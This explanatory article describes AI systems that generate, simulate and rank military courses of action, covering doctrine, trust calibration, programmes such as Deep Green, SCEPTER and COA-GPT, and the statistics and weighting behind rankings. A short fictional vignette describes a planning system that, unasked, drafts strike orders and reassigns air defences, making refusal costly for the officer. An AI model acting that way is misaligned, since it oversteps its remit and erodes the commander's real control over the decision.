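# AI that proposes military courses of action: ranking options, explaining them and calibrating officers' trust

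## Courses of action and the officer's part in choosing them

A course of action is one possible way of carrying out a military mission, planned in enough detail for a commander to compare it with others. Staff officers abbreviate the term to "COA", and "option" means the same thing. Headquarters staff have drawn up options by hand for generations, using maps, tables and debate. Armed forces are now building software that does part of that work. It takes a commander's aims, generates possible plans, simulates how each might turn out and gives an officer a ranked list to choose from.

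Such software is a decision support system, which informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. Some of it is already in use. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. Agent Network continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns the results into options within seconds, while people still select the targets. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded planning software for much longer, and the US Air Force has tested software against human planners in a series of experiments called DASH.

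In a hypothetical case, a headquarters must move 60 patients from a field hospital to a port by 06:00. Option A uses the direct road, Option B takes a longer road to the north, and Option C flies the patients out by helicopter in two trips. The staff and the software both plan the move within limits set by the commander's intent, which states the operation's purpose and the result it must achieve.

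### The seven steps

The US Army plans with the military decision-making process (MDMP). *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial digest of doctrine from The Lightning Press, gives its official definition as an iterative method for understanding the situation and mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. The process has seven steps, which the U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations* already set out. Kuczynski's *Military Decision-Making Process* (2023) names FM 5-0 of May 2022 as the current field manual for the process.

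| Step | In the evacuation | Who does it once planning software arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | The order comes in: 60 patients, the port, 06:00 | People |
| 2. Mission analysis | The staff establish what roads, vehicles, aircraft and threats they face; the commander states the intent | People, with software gathering data |
| 3. Course of action development | Options A, B and C take shape | Software generates; officers add and strike out |
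| 4. Course of action analysis (wargaming) | Each option meets bad weather, breakdowns and an enemy | Software simulates; officers question the assumptions |
| 5. Course of action comparison | A, B and C stand side by side against the commander's criteria | Software scores and ranks |
| 6. Course of action approval | The commander picks one, amends it or sends the staff back | The commander |
| 7. Orders production | Drivers, aircrews and medics get their instructions | People, perhaps from a machine's draft |

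The AI does steps three to five, and the argument for giving it these steps starts with how staffs do them now. In wargaming, officers test an option against an opponent's likely reactions, in a cycle of action, reaction and counteraction. *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process*, a 2020 paper, describes this work as manual and subjective, with many assumptions left untested and very few options considered. Lack of time makes this worse. An Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, reports that planning time is often extremely limited, both on operations and in training, and that units then skip steps. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, a 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, reported an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College that applied large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to staff wargaming. The article is an advocate's account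 and presents the experiment as a model for the wider force.

Designers disagree about which planning step the machine should start with. *The Wargaming Commodity Course of Action Automated Analysis Method* (2021) takes the staff's finished mission analysis as its input and computes the remaining steps to a recommended option. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, would automate mission analysis too, with a language model interpreting the operational plan. That makes an early mistake more serious. Park and colleagues warn that an imprecise picture of the battlefield undermines the forecast of what the enemy will do and the plans based on it. For example, if the map data in the evacuation still show a bridge that fell last week, every simulation of option A will send vehicles across it.

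According to the account in War on the Rocks, the commander still decides how much risk and loss to accept, while the staff officer's job shifts from building the analysis to questioning it. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, finds a historical reason for keeping people in these roles. American forces in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, so a ranking computed from them would have been worthless despite its precision. A later study found that only 2 percent of American commanders had thought the count an effective measure.

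### Five tests of an option

Doctrine asks five things of an option before anybody compares it with another.

- It must be feasible: the unit can carry it out with the time, space and resources it has. Option C fails if the helicopters cannot refuel between the lifts.
- It must be acceptable, meaning that the result justifies the cost and the risk. Sending ambulances through a known minefield might get most of the patients to the port on time, and few commanders would sign the order.
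- It must be suitable, which is to say that it accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent. A safer hospital inland would protect the patients and still leave the mission undone, because the order says the port.
- It must be distinguishable from the others. Option A with the convoy leaving ten minutes later is still option A.
- It must be complete. A plan that delivers 60 patients to a quay where nobody is waiting to receive them has left out a task.

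The chart in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* describes the last two in one line each: options differ from each other, and they address all the tasks.

Software handles some of these tests better than others. Feasibility is mostly arithmetic about fuel, distance, vehicles and hours. It is close to what evaluators of planning software call viability, meaning that an option would work given the constraints of the problem. A high rate of viable options therefore doesn't show that the options are acceptable. Acceptability depends on what the commander is willing to risk at the time, which isn't in any database until someone enters it. Distinguishability needs more attention than it gets with hand-drawn plans, because a program can quickly produce forty variants of one option that look like a wide choice.

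These tests are pass/fail. The staff then compare the remaining options by scoring them on evaluation criteria such as speed or risk to the patients, with some criteria weighted more heavily than others. The weighting is easy to get wrong, even in written guidance. In April 2016, a change to the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) corrected errors in how to weight the criteria. The Marine chart also lists the commander's evaluation criteria among the inputs to the wargame, so they are set before anyone has seen a result. According to the chart, the wargame should produce not only a score but also "branches and sequels" (prepared departures from the plan and follow-on operations), which a program that outputs only a ranking omits.

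### Inform, recommend or act

Planning systems differ in how much they leave to the officer. Some only provide information, such as which road is open and how many ambulances have fuel. Others rank the courses of action and leave the decision to the officer. A third kind acts unless someone vetoes it, so a convoy leaves at the set hour if nobody objects. Ranking, and the questions of trust it raises, belong to the second kind.

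Products blur these distinctions. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) separate decision support from the physical control of things like drone swarms, and sort the uses of decision support into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. They note that vendors routinely sell all of these in one package. Some early demonstrations offered a single chat assistant that would identify enemy units, generate courses of action and send commands to a remote vehicle, which combines informing, recommending and something close to acting.

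The arrangements can be distinguished by what happens if the officer does nothing. When software only recommends, nobody moves, but approving and refusing can still take very different amounts of effort. In a fictional vignette in Military Strategy Magazine, a planning system fills an officer's screen, unasked, with drafted strike orders and air defences already reassigned. The decision is still formally hers, but approval would take a moment, while refusal would mean planning again from the beginning under time pressure.

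### Recognising one workable plan

The seven steps are based on the idea that good decisions come from comparing several options. In the 1980s the US Army Research Institute funded a study of whether experienced people under pressure work that way. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. Each commander described one difficult, non-routine fire. The interviewers then built a timeline of the fire and asked about the points where the commander could have acted differently, 156 in all. They found evidence that the commander had compared two or more options at fewer than 12 percent of these points. At over 80 percent, the commander had recognised a familiar type of situation, and the typical action for it had come to mind with the recognition. The team called this a recognition-primed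 decision.

According to an account of the research in a USDA Forest Service publication, commanders judged a single option by imagining how it would play out, without comparing it to others. If the imagined version worked, the commander carried out the option. If it didn't, the commander modified it, and rejected it only if the modifications failed. Commanders wanted a workable plan and did not search for the best one.

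The evidence relies on people recalling their own reasoning, sometimes long afterwards, and Klein and colleagues grant that introspection gives no direct access to thought. To avoid overlooking deliberate comparison, interviewers first pressed for accounts of it and looked for another description only when they could not get one. A bigger limitation is that the firefighters often made decisions in seconds, whereas a headquarters planning an evacuation may have hours.

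Later work applied the idea to military planning. *The Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, by Ross, Klein and colleagues, reports Peter Thunholm's finding that a recognition-based planning method raised planning tempo by about 20 percent over the seven-step process and produced somewhat bolder plans. The Swedish Army adopted a variant. Thunholm and Klein both co-wrote the article, so it presents the case of the method's proponents. An Army monograph, *The 7-Step Model*, counters that recognition depends on experience, which officers may lack because a future enemy may use unfamiliar tactics and the Army promotes officers into posts that are new to them. It recommends continuing to teach junior leaders the seven steps and adopting the recognition-based method alongside them.

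Both sides of that dispute matter to anyone designing a ranked list. An experienced officer may already have a plan in mind, such as taking the northern road, and look for it in the list. If it is at the top, she feels confirmed and may read no further. If it is at the bottom, either she or the software has missed something, and she can't tell which from a column of scores. To find out, she has to imagine the top option playing out, as the fire commanders did, and for that she needs to know the events behind its score, such as which vehicles leave when and what they pass. A newly promoted officer may recognise nothing and have only the ranking to go on.

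Klein and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which training in analytical methods improved people's decisions when they had enough time but showed no sign of a benefit when they were rushed. Software removes most of the hours that comparing options used to take, but an officer still needs a few minutes to check the result, and hurried staff will be tempted to cut that check.

### Trust and reliance

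Trust in a planning system is an officer's belief that it will give sound advice in a given situation. Reliance is what the officer does with the advice. An observer can record whether the officer accepted, changed or rejected an option, but has to ask about trust or infer it. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust more strictly, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system shape that attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

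Officers who trust the software don't always rely on it. An officer may trust it but have no time to consult it, or may have more confidence in her own judgement. Lee and See therefore argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. A questionnaire showing high trust is, by itself, weak evidence of what officers will do in practice.

Officers can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper, which set the vocabulary, calls these errors "misuse" and "disuse". Over-reliance, which many researchers call automation bias, means accepting advice that the officer could have recognised as wrong, while under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring sound advice. Lee and See give a real example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators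 in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that might have helped them.

The words "could have recognised" matter when someone has to assign blame. If the software ranks option A first while a patrol report of a blocked road lies unread on the officer's desk, accepting A is over-reliance. If the enemy instead blocks the road an hour after the convoy leaves, and nothing available at the time pointed to it, the officer made the same choice but was unlucky. The outcome alone, good or bad, doesn't prove whether she relied too much on the software.

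Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for automating a job without regard for the effect on the people still doing it, so that their role becomes a by-product of the automation. This failure begins before any officer uses the system. A headquarters commits it when it buys software to generate, simulate and rank courses of action, and gives the officer whatever tasks remain.

Most of the research aims at one remedy, trust calibration, which means bringing trust and reliance into line with how reliable the system is in each kind of situation. Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and capability, and add two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes; an officer who trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part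 of the system at the right time. The evacuation software might estimate road journeys well and helicopter turnarounds badly, so an officer with a single overall opinion of it will be wrong about at least one of them. Her trust also has to change over time, since a ranking that was reliable at midnight may not be reliable at four if the weather no longer matches the simulation.

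## Generating options and simulating their outcomes

The evacuation order gives a number of patients, a destination and a deadline, but a simulator also needs to be given which vehicles leave at which minute, the coordinates of the road they take, and what the drivers do if they find it blocked. A person or a program has to supply these details for every option, and for the enemy's plans, before software can simulate any option. Planning systems differ mainly in who or what supplies the details, and each approach has its own weaknesses.

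### Deep Green: officers draw, software looks ahead

In July 2007 DARPA asked industry for a system, called Deep Green, that would help commanders notice early that a plan was failing and have alternatives ready (Washington Technology, *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'*, 2007). The name alludes to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 (USC Viterbi, *Beyond Chess*, 2008).

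In the design, a commander sketches a plan on a screen while explaining it aloud. Software called Commander's Associate converts the sketch and speech into a plan that a computer can execute. A simulator, Blitzkrieg, takes at least one friendly and one enemy plan, plays them against each other and generates a branching set of possible futures. Crystal Ball then estimates how likely each future is. Once the operation starts, it revises those estimates as reports come in, and if a good outcome is becoming less likely, it alerts the staff to prepare another option.

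AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, written before the work began, describes the normal practice of running a simulation hundreds or thousands of times, playing the plan through from its start to some end point each time, and sorting the results into categories. Colonel John Surdu, who managed the Deep Green programme, objected that most combat models favour the middle of the statistical curve. He wanted its simulator, Blitzkrieg, to produce qualitatively different outcomes directly. When two forces meet, for example, one side might collapse quickly, the losing side might break off and leave the winner to decide whether to pursue, or both sides might take heavy losses and withdraw. Blitzkrieg would follow each branch until it reached a stopping condition.

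Researchers at the University of Southern California worked on looking ahead in this way when units move continuously, unlike chess pieces, and commanders see only part of the battlefield. Their program divided time into stretches in which the units' activities did not interfere with one another, and jumped from one stretch to the next. It could often calculate the result of a stretch instead of sampling it many times. The team tried the method in Arena War, a simple combat game, where the commander first had to enter his own plan and what he expected the opponent to do.

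Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* records that DARPA had also envisaged software that generated options automatically. According to Surdu, however, people would generate the options and make the decisions, while the software explored the consequences. An officer therefore knew where each plan had come from, but the system could only explore plans that somebody had thought of.

*Encoding Plans Using the Military Scenario Definition Language (MSDL)* (Arcila and Reece, 2010) describes how the test team converted the experts' plans by hand into a modified scenario language. The language had no condition for "seize", so the team defined it as a friendly unit on the objective with no enemy there. One officer ordered a cavalry unit to screen four objectives and meant the unit to reach them in the sequence listed, so the team had to write a rule for this. If someone deleted an objective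 from the map but left a reference to it in the file, the system searched for it in an endless loop. The experts learned that a computer could not interpret many features of a staff's handwritten plan, and they compromised. A plan can lose some of its meaning before the first simulation starts, and the results will not show the loss.

The goal of the first phase of DARPA's Deep Green program was to analyse three options each for friendly and enemy forces in under 30 minutes, and the goal of the final phase was to do it in three minutes. In June 2008 the contractor SAIC announced a contract worth more than $42 million over three years if DARPA took up every extension, according to SpaceWar's *SAIC Awarded Contract From DARPA To Support Deep Green Program* (2008). Two years later Arcila and Reece still described the systems as delicate and in early development.

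The programme's public results were more modest. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA draws upon Adapx for C2 solution*, DARPA gave the firm Adapx $1.8 million to fit its sketch-and-speech interface to existing command systems. Army Technology, a trade news site, places that contract in the programme's third phase. Adapx finished developing the interface in 2011, and the vendor Hyssos Tech now sells it as Sketch-Thru-Plan. There is no public sign that Blitzkrieg or Crystal Ball reached a working headquarters, or that anyone checked Crystal Ball's likelihoods against real events.

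### Search by software agents

SCEPTER (Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency), a later DARPA programme, uses software agents to write the plans. These programs control simulated units and pursue a goal without a script, trying actions in a simulation, observing the results and trying again. The argument for this method is that it can find plans nobody on the staff would have drawn up, and DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes the goal as novel and surprising courses of action.

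Trial and error takes a very large number of runs, and detailed military simulators are slow. DARPA's *Improving Battle Planning through AI*, a set of answers to companies bidding for a 2025 small-business contract, says that one hour of an operation can take three hours or more to simulate. At that rate, simulating a three-week campaign once would take nine weeks.

SCEPTER uses model abstraction, which means replacing a detailed simulator with a simpler one that keeps only what drives the outcome. According to Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI*, BAE Systems, one of three contractors, runs an existing military simulator to produce data, and a learning program uses the data to build a simplified copy. The copy needs far less computing power, so agents can practise in it repeatedly.

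BAE's Marco Pravia acknowledges that experts have to judge which details are trivial. A simplified evacuation model might include the road distances and the chance of an ambush but leave out the time needed to load each stretcher. On most nights that would do no harm, but if loading in the dark takes an extra half-hour, the model could wrongly predict that the patients will reach the port by 06:00.

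Other abstractions reduce the number of combinations. Ten units with five possible moves each have nearly ten million combinations of moves at a single moment. If the model treats them as two groups of five that don't affect each other, it has only 6,250 combinations to examine. DARPA lists several techniques of this kind, such as letting only nearby units interact, or tracing cause and effect to find small groups of agents that influence one another. The reduction depends on the groups being independent, and ambulances and helicopters on separate routes, for example, still affect each other if they draw on the same fuel.

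DARPA claims that these techniques allow exploration at 10,000 to 100,000 times real time, in scenarios with up to 10,000 agents. A three-week campaign would take about three minutes at the lower speed and 18 seconds at the higher. These speeds don't measure how often the simplified and detailed models agree on which plan is better.

The other two contractors build more human knowledge into the search. Parallax Advanced Research has experts draw flowcharts in which each event leads to a limited set of plausible responses. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one with almost a thousand events. Charles River Analytics uses rules of thumb to narrow the agents' choices. Its researchers Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* that a simplified model ran about 10,000 times faster than real time. They tested the approach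 in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, after adding naval and undersea forces to it. Charles River Analytics received $4 million for the first phase of SCEPTER and $9.9 million for the second.

Agents search huge numbers of plans in the fast model, the best few go to a detailed simulator that the military already trusts, and people review what is left. This makes sensible use of limited computing time and even more limited human attention. The detailed simulator can expose a plan that scored well only because the fast model left something out, but a good plan that the fast model scored badly never reaches it.

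Human review is also less rigorous than the term suggests. Aaron Kofford, the programme manager, told Breaking Defense that planning experts would look at the results and say whether they were useful. He said the work was then still at the "can this possibly work?" stage.

Under the 2025 small-business contract, DARPA expects to supply 100,000 or more options itself and asks the contractor only to simulate them quickly. Its example is a three-week option simulated in 500 seconds, more than 3,500 times real time. At that speed, one machine would need about 19 months to run 100,000 options in sequence, so DARPA would need many machines as well as fast models. The output must be a distribution of likely developments, which gives an officer more information than a single score would. DARPA also expects human planners to be able to override the system, but it lists explanations and audit trails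 as desirable, not required.

Simulated enemies tend to be less inventive than real ones. For the small-business contract, DARPA will supply the plans for all sides and does not expect the enemy to behave unpredictably. DARPA's *Constructive Machine Learning Battles with Adversary Tactics* describes a separate programme, now complete, that aimed to generate enemy brigades able to adapt to American moves.

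### A language model with doctrine in its prompt

A language model can propose a plan without first training in the simulator. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory gave a commercial model its instructions in the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. They used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, one that accepted only text and one that also accepted an annotated satellite image.

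The prompt gives the model the role of a commander's assistant and allows two commands: move to a point while fighting anything on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. The model must assign one of these to every friendly unit. It must also give each plan a name and an overview explaining why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. The doctrine consists of a few sentences naming the forms of manoeuvre and the basic offensive and defensive tasks.

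The researchers then add the mission, a description of the terrain with the coordinates of four bridges, and the type and position of every unit on both sides. The model returns a plan within seconds, in a format the simulator can execute. The overview's statement that the plan is feasible should not reassure anyone by itself, because the same model wrote the plan and nobody has yet calculated the fuel and time it requires.

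The commander sees the plan as arrows on a map with a short summary, then types corrections and receives new versions until satisfied. The simulation comes after that. The method's best feature for a headquarters is that an officer can redirect the plan in ordinary language without retraining anything.

The test scenario, Operation TigerClaw, ran in StarCraft II with the game's units altered to resemble military ones. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective. The score rose by ten points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by ten for each friendly unit lost and each retreat back over a bridge. For each variant of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five plans and ran each one ten times. They compared the results with those of a human expert who played 15 games and those of two earlier methods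 based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. One of these methods also used a human demonstration to arrange its training from easier to harder tasks.

| System | What it received | Result in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Images or unit positions | Lower average score than text-only COA-GPT |
| Reinforcement learning with a staged curriculum | The same, plus one human demonstration; 112,000 simulated battles of training | The best earlier AI method; also below text-only COA-GPT |
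| COA-GPT, text only | Written mission data | Beat all the earlier AI methods on average, before any feedback |
| COA-GPT with an image | Written data and an annotated satellite image | About equal to the earlier methods; ahead of them after feedback |
| Human expert | Live control by mouse and keyboard | Highest average score, fewest own losses, most enemy losses |

The best version of COA-GPT finished 3.4 percent below the human expert's average score. That figure understates the gap, because COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did, and trading a friendly unit for an enemy unit leaves the score unchanged. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more units because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the expert and the learning programs could change theirs throughout the battle. A commander's staff would also be able to change orders during a battle.

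The test was also small because its fifty runs covered only five plans. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan turn out much alike, and most of the variation came from differences among the plans. The fifty runs therefore provide little more evidence than five would about how well the model plans.

The feedback was also scripted. In every case the first correction told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft. The next sent the scout to a particular bridge and split the remaining ground forces into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. Identical wording made the comparison fair, and the higher scores show that the model could follow a correction. But the scores also depend on how good the corrections were, and the people who wrote them knew that the enemy would hold fixed positions and fly a fixed patrol. A real commander without that knowledge might give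 worse corrections.

The Army tried COA-GPT with soldiers at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) appeared on 24 July, during the exercise, and reports no results. According to the article, officers can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map, through an interface developed with Hyssos Tech, which sells Deep Green's old sketching tool. The Army doesn't say whether the interface is the same product. The article also says that researchers can swap components in and out, so the 2024 scores, which came from two GPT-4 models, may be of little use to an officer judging the version at Fort Irwin.

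Fluent writing can also keep readers from noticing that the model never received the intent. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, 2026) presents a software vendor's small test bench, which pits generated plans against each other and gives them synthetic scores. Vidra found that each scenario's description had been stored in a file where it had no effect on the plans. A buyer can check for this fault in an afternoon by changing the order so that the patients must go inland instead of to the port, then seeing whether the options change.

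### Varying an existing plan

The third method starts from worked-out plans and alters them piece by piece. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a mechanised battalion defending Rådmansö, an area on the Swedish coast. The researchers marked 14 places where fighting could occur, called boxes, and each option assigns each platoon to a box. Sixteen different platoons can be arranged in about two quintillion (2 × 10¹⁸) ways, far too many to test.

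The program starts with 256 arrangements that a statistical method has spread widely across the possibilities. It simulates them, ranks them and creates new ones in two ways:

- In 40 percent of cases it picks an arrangement, favouring those with good scores, and moves one platoon to another box, usually a nearby one.
- In the remaining 60 percent it uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It normally combines two good arrangements, taking each platoon's position from one "parent" or the other. One time in 20 it moves a random platoon to a random box instead.

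The program simulates each new arrangement, adds it to the pool and discards the worst. It stops when the best 40 have not changed for 17 rounds in a row. With ten platoons, it examined about 4,500 arrangements in an average of 456 seconds, using 12 processor cores. An officer in a hurry can stop it early and use the best plan found so far.

Leaving out constants, the score is 1.1 times the enemy's remaining combat value minus 0.2 times the battalion's own, and lower is better. A plan therefore scores better than another if it loses five more units of the battalion's combat value but removes one more from the enemy force that breaks through. A commander who disagrees with this trade-off can see it in the formula and change it, whereas a language model's ranking of plans comes with no such formula.

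Schubert and colleagues calculate losses from tables used at the Army's school at Fort Leavenworth. They ignore terrain and weather, and all friendly units travel at 30 kilometres an hour. The 16 enemy platoons keep to their fixed routes however the fighting goes. But when friendly units win a fight, the program tries many ways of redeploying them and continues with whichever turns out best, which no real commander can do. In this scenario, seven platoons were enough to stop the attack. Stopping an enemy that could change its route after the first fight might well take more.

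To avoid near-duplicate options, the program also groups arrangements with similar placements and scores, then shows the best of each group. For seven platoons it found 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning arrangement. The 14 arrangements in the top group were all variations on sending most of the infantry to the same box.

In 2021 the US Army's C5ISR Center was working with the research organisation MITRE on an Artificial Intelligence Course of Action Recommender, which applies a similar idea to the commander's own plan. According to C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, the tool takes the commander's objectives, priorities and original plan, tests alternatives in a ground-combat simulation and shows on a graph how each compares with the original. Users can also play back an option like a video. The developers said the tool had found alternatives that performed better in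 the simulation than commanders' own plans.

Starting from the commander's plan makes the results easier to judge, since the officer already knows one of the plans on the graph. But if that plan is poor, the search may stay too close to it. The tool can also only recommend what its simulation covers, which in 2021 was mostly land combat. Cyberattacks were particularly hard to simulate, because one could in principle stop an entire operation but very rarely would. The developers considered representing them by reducing a unit's combat power or the range of its systems.

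### Too few runs, or the wrong model

Most simulators account for chance by running each option many times, however the option was generated. Suppose the staff run each evacuation option 400 times. In every run the software randomly draws new weather, breakdowns and enemy activity, moves the vehicles or aircraft, and records whether all 60 patients reached the port by 06:00. The share of successful runs estimates how often the plan would succeed, whereas a single run would show only that it can succeed or can fail.

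| Option | On-time runs out of 400 | On-time rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct road | 328 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| B, northern road | 312 | 78% | 74% to 82% |
| C, helicopters in two trips | 360 | 90% | 87% to 93% |

The last column shows how far luck in the draws could plausibly have shifted each rate. A ranked list would put A above B, but the four-point gap between them is also partly luck. To see how much, the staff need the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary if they repeated the whole exercise:

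√(0.82 × 0.18 / 400 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 400) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The 95 percent interval for A's advantage over B extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 points, to each side of the estimate, from about −1.5 to +9.5 points. A did better in the simulation, but B could be slightly better. C's eight-point lead over A has an interval of roughly 3 to 13 points, so luck in the draws is unlikely to explain it.

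If the rates stayed at 82 and 78 percent, the interval would exclude zero once the staff had run each option about 770 times:

1.96² × (0.82 × 0.18 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.04² ≈ 766

At that point, an observed gap of four points is just large enough. Staff who want an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of that size need about 1,570 runs of each option. They can often use fewer if A and B face the same simulated storms and breakdowns, so that neither benefits from easier conditions.

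Luck becomes a bigger problem when the software searches through many options. If 100,000 options would all truly succeed 80 percent of the time and each were simulated 400 times, the top one would score about 88 percent by chance alone. An officer who saw only that option would think it was unusually good. Rerunning the leading options with new random draws removes most of this error, and it takes little computing time because only a few options need it.

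Running a simulation more times doesn't correct errors in its model of the world. If the map still shows the fallen bridge as standing, 40,000 runs of option A will narrow its interval to between 81.6 and 82.4 percent, but the ambulances still won't be able to cross the river. DARPA plans to test a fast model against the simulator it was built from. This measures how closely the model matches the simulator, but a model that matches closely will also reproduce the simulator's mistakes.

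An error of this kind rarely affects every option equally. Option C scores best in the evacuation, but it depends on the helicopters' turnaround time between trips. If the model assumes faster refuelling than the crews can manage, C's lead may be an error that more runs of the same model would not reveal. The staff can lengthen the turnaround time in the model and run the options again. If C then drops below A, somebody should ask the airfield how long refuelling really takes.

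## Ranking the options without hiding the uncertainty

If the options are ranked only by punctuality in simulation, the helicopters come first, then the direct road and then the northern road. But the headquarters also needs aircraft for other casualties, and it wants a plan that still works if something goes wrong. Someone has to decide how much each measure counts before they can be combined into one ranking.

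### From several measures to one score

The usual method is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is an option's score on measure i, wᵢ is the weight of that measure, and the weights add up to 1. The evacuation options are scored on three measures, each from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Timeliness is the simulated on-time rate. Robustness is the staff's judgement of how well the option would cope with a blocked road, a storm or a breakdown. The third measure reflects how many vehicles and aircraft stay free for other tasks.

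| Option | Timeliness | Robustness | Assets kept free | S, weights 0.6/0.2/0.2 | S, weights 0.8/0.1/0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct road | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.732 | 0.776 |
| B, northern road | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.758 | 0.769 |
| C, helicopters | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.660 | 0.780 |

With the first set of weights, B ranks first with a score of 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.758, and C ranks last. The second set reverses the order, although the roads, the aircraft and the simulation results are the same.

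Under the first set of weights, one extra percentage point of punctuality is worth three points of robustness; under the second, it is worth eight. Whoever set the weights, even a programmer choosing default values, made a value judgement about how much risk of a late arrival to accept for a sturdier plan. An officer who sees only the final ranking can't tell that anyone made this judgement, let alone disagree with it, so she needs to see the weights and be able to change them.

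She also needs to know how sensitive the order is. If robustness and free assets split the remaining weight equally, the order changes three times as timeliness gains weight:

| Weight on timeliness | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 0.758 | B, A, C |
| 0.758 to 0.780 | A, B, C |
| 0.780 to 0.789 | A, C, B |
| Above 0.789 | C, A, B |

Each of the three options ranks first at some timeliness weight between 0.6 and 0.8. Few commanders could say whether the weight should be 0.75 or 0.79, but in this case the choice changes which option ranks first.

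### The decision matrix on paper

Military staffs ranked options long before they had planning software. In the US Army journal Army Chemical Review (2016), Schropfer, then a captain, explained the decision matrix that staffs use to compare courses of action. For each criterion, the staff give the best option a 1, the next a 2 and so on. They multiply each rank by the criterion's weight and add up the results for each option, and the option with the lowest total ranks first. Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison* teaches the same method without weights and claims that it minimises "perceptual bias".

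The matrix makes a staff consider every option on every criterion, but ranks discard the size of the differences, and in the evacuation that changes which option comes first. Unweighted, A wins with the lowest total, 5, against 6 for B and 7 for C. If timeliness counts three times as much as each of the other criteria (the same proportions as 0.6/0.2/0.2), A and C tie on 9 and B comes last with 12. Schropfer settles a tie in favour of the option that does better on the most important criterion, so C would win and the patients would go by helicopter. With the same proportions, the weighted scores put B first. B is only four points behind A on timeliness and 30 points ahead on robustness, but a matrix of ranks counts both gaps as one place.

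Schropfer worried mainly about overly large weights. In his example, four criteria have weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the lower total wins. Option A is better on the first criterion and option B on the other three, yet both total 18, and the tie goes to A. With a top weight of 5, B wins with 16 to A's 17. He therefore wants the largest weight to be at least one less than the sum of the others. With three criteria, that rules out any extra weight, so the triple weight on timeliness breaks his rule. The rule stops one criterion from deciding the ranking alone, but sometimes a commander wants it to. For example, if the hospital ship sails at 06:00 regardless of who is aboard, timeliness should probably dominate.

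He also warns that people can confuse the direction of the weights. Because low totals are good, giving the important criterion a larger weight can look like a mistake, and giving the larger weight to the least important criterion instead can reverse the recommendation. Software that mixes ranks, where low is good, with scores, where high is good, is prone to the same error. A buyer can test for it by raising the weight of a criterion on which one option is clearly best and checking that this option never falls in the ranking.

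A less visible problem arises when a scoring method rescales every measure so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the staff do this to the evacuation scores and keep the weights at 0.6/0.2/0.2, C gets 0.60, A 0.45 and B 0.38. B drops from first to last because rescaling turns a 12-point spread in punctuality into the full range from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.6 therefore means little until somebody states what a move from 0 to 1 represents. Adding a very poor fourth option would also change the scores of the other three.

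In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught Army planning, suggests showing the quantities behind a ranking. In his example of two ways to deal with enemy air defences, artillery ranks first and deception second, but a commander may want to know that artillery gives sixty minutes without enemy fire and deception thirty. He would compare plans by measuring how far each reduces two to four of the most serious risks. Risks to the mission always get more weight than risks to the force, but how much more is "completely at the planner's discretion".

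That leaves a lot of discretion over a number that can decide the outcome. Schropfer writes that the staff develop the criteria and the commander approves them, and that the entries in the matrix are largely subjective and may change. Software doesn't remove this subjectivity. Each timeliness score in the evacuation comes from 400 simulated runs, but a robustness score of 0.50 is somebody's opinion. Adding the two gives a total with three decimal places that all look equally reliable.

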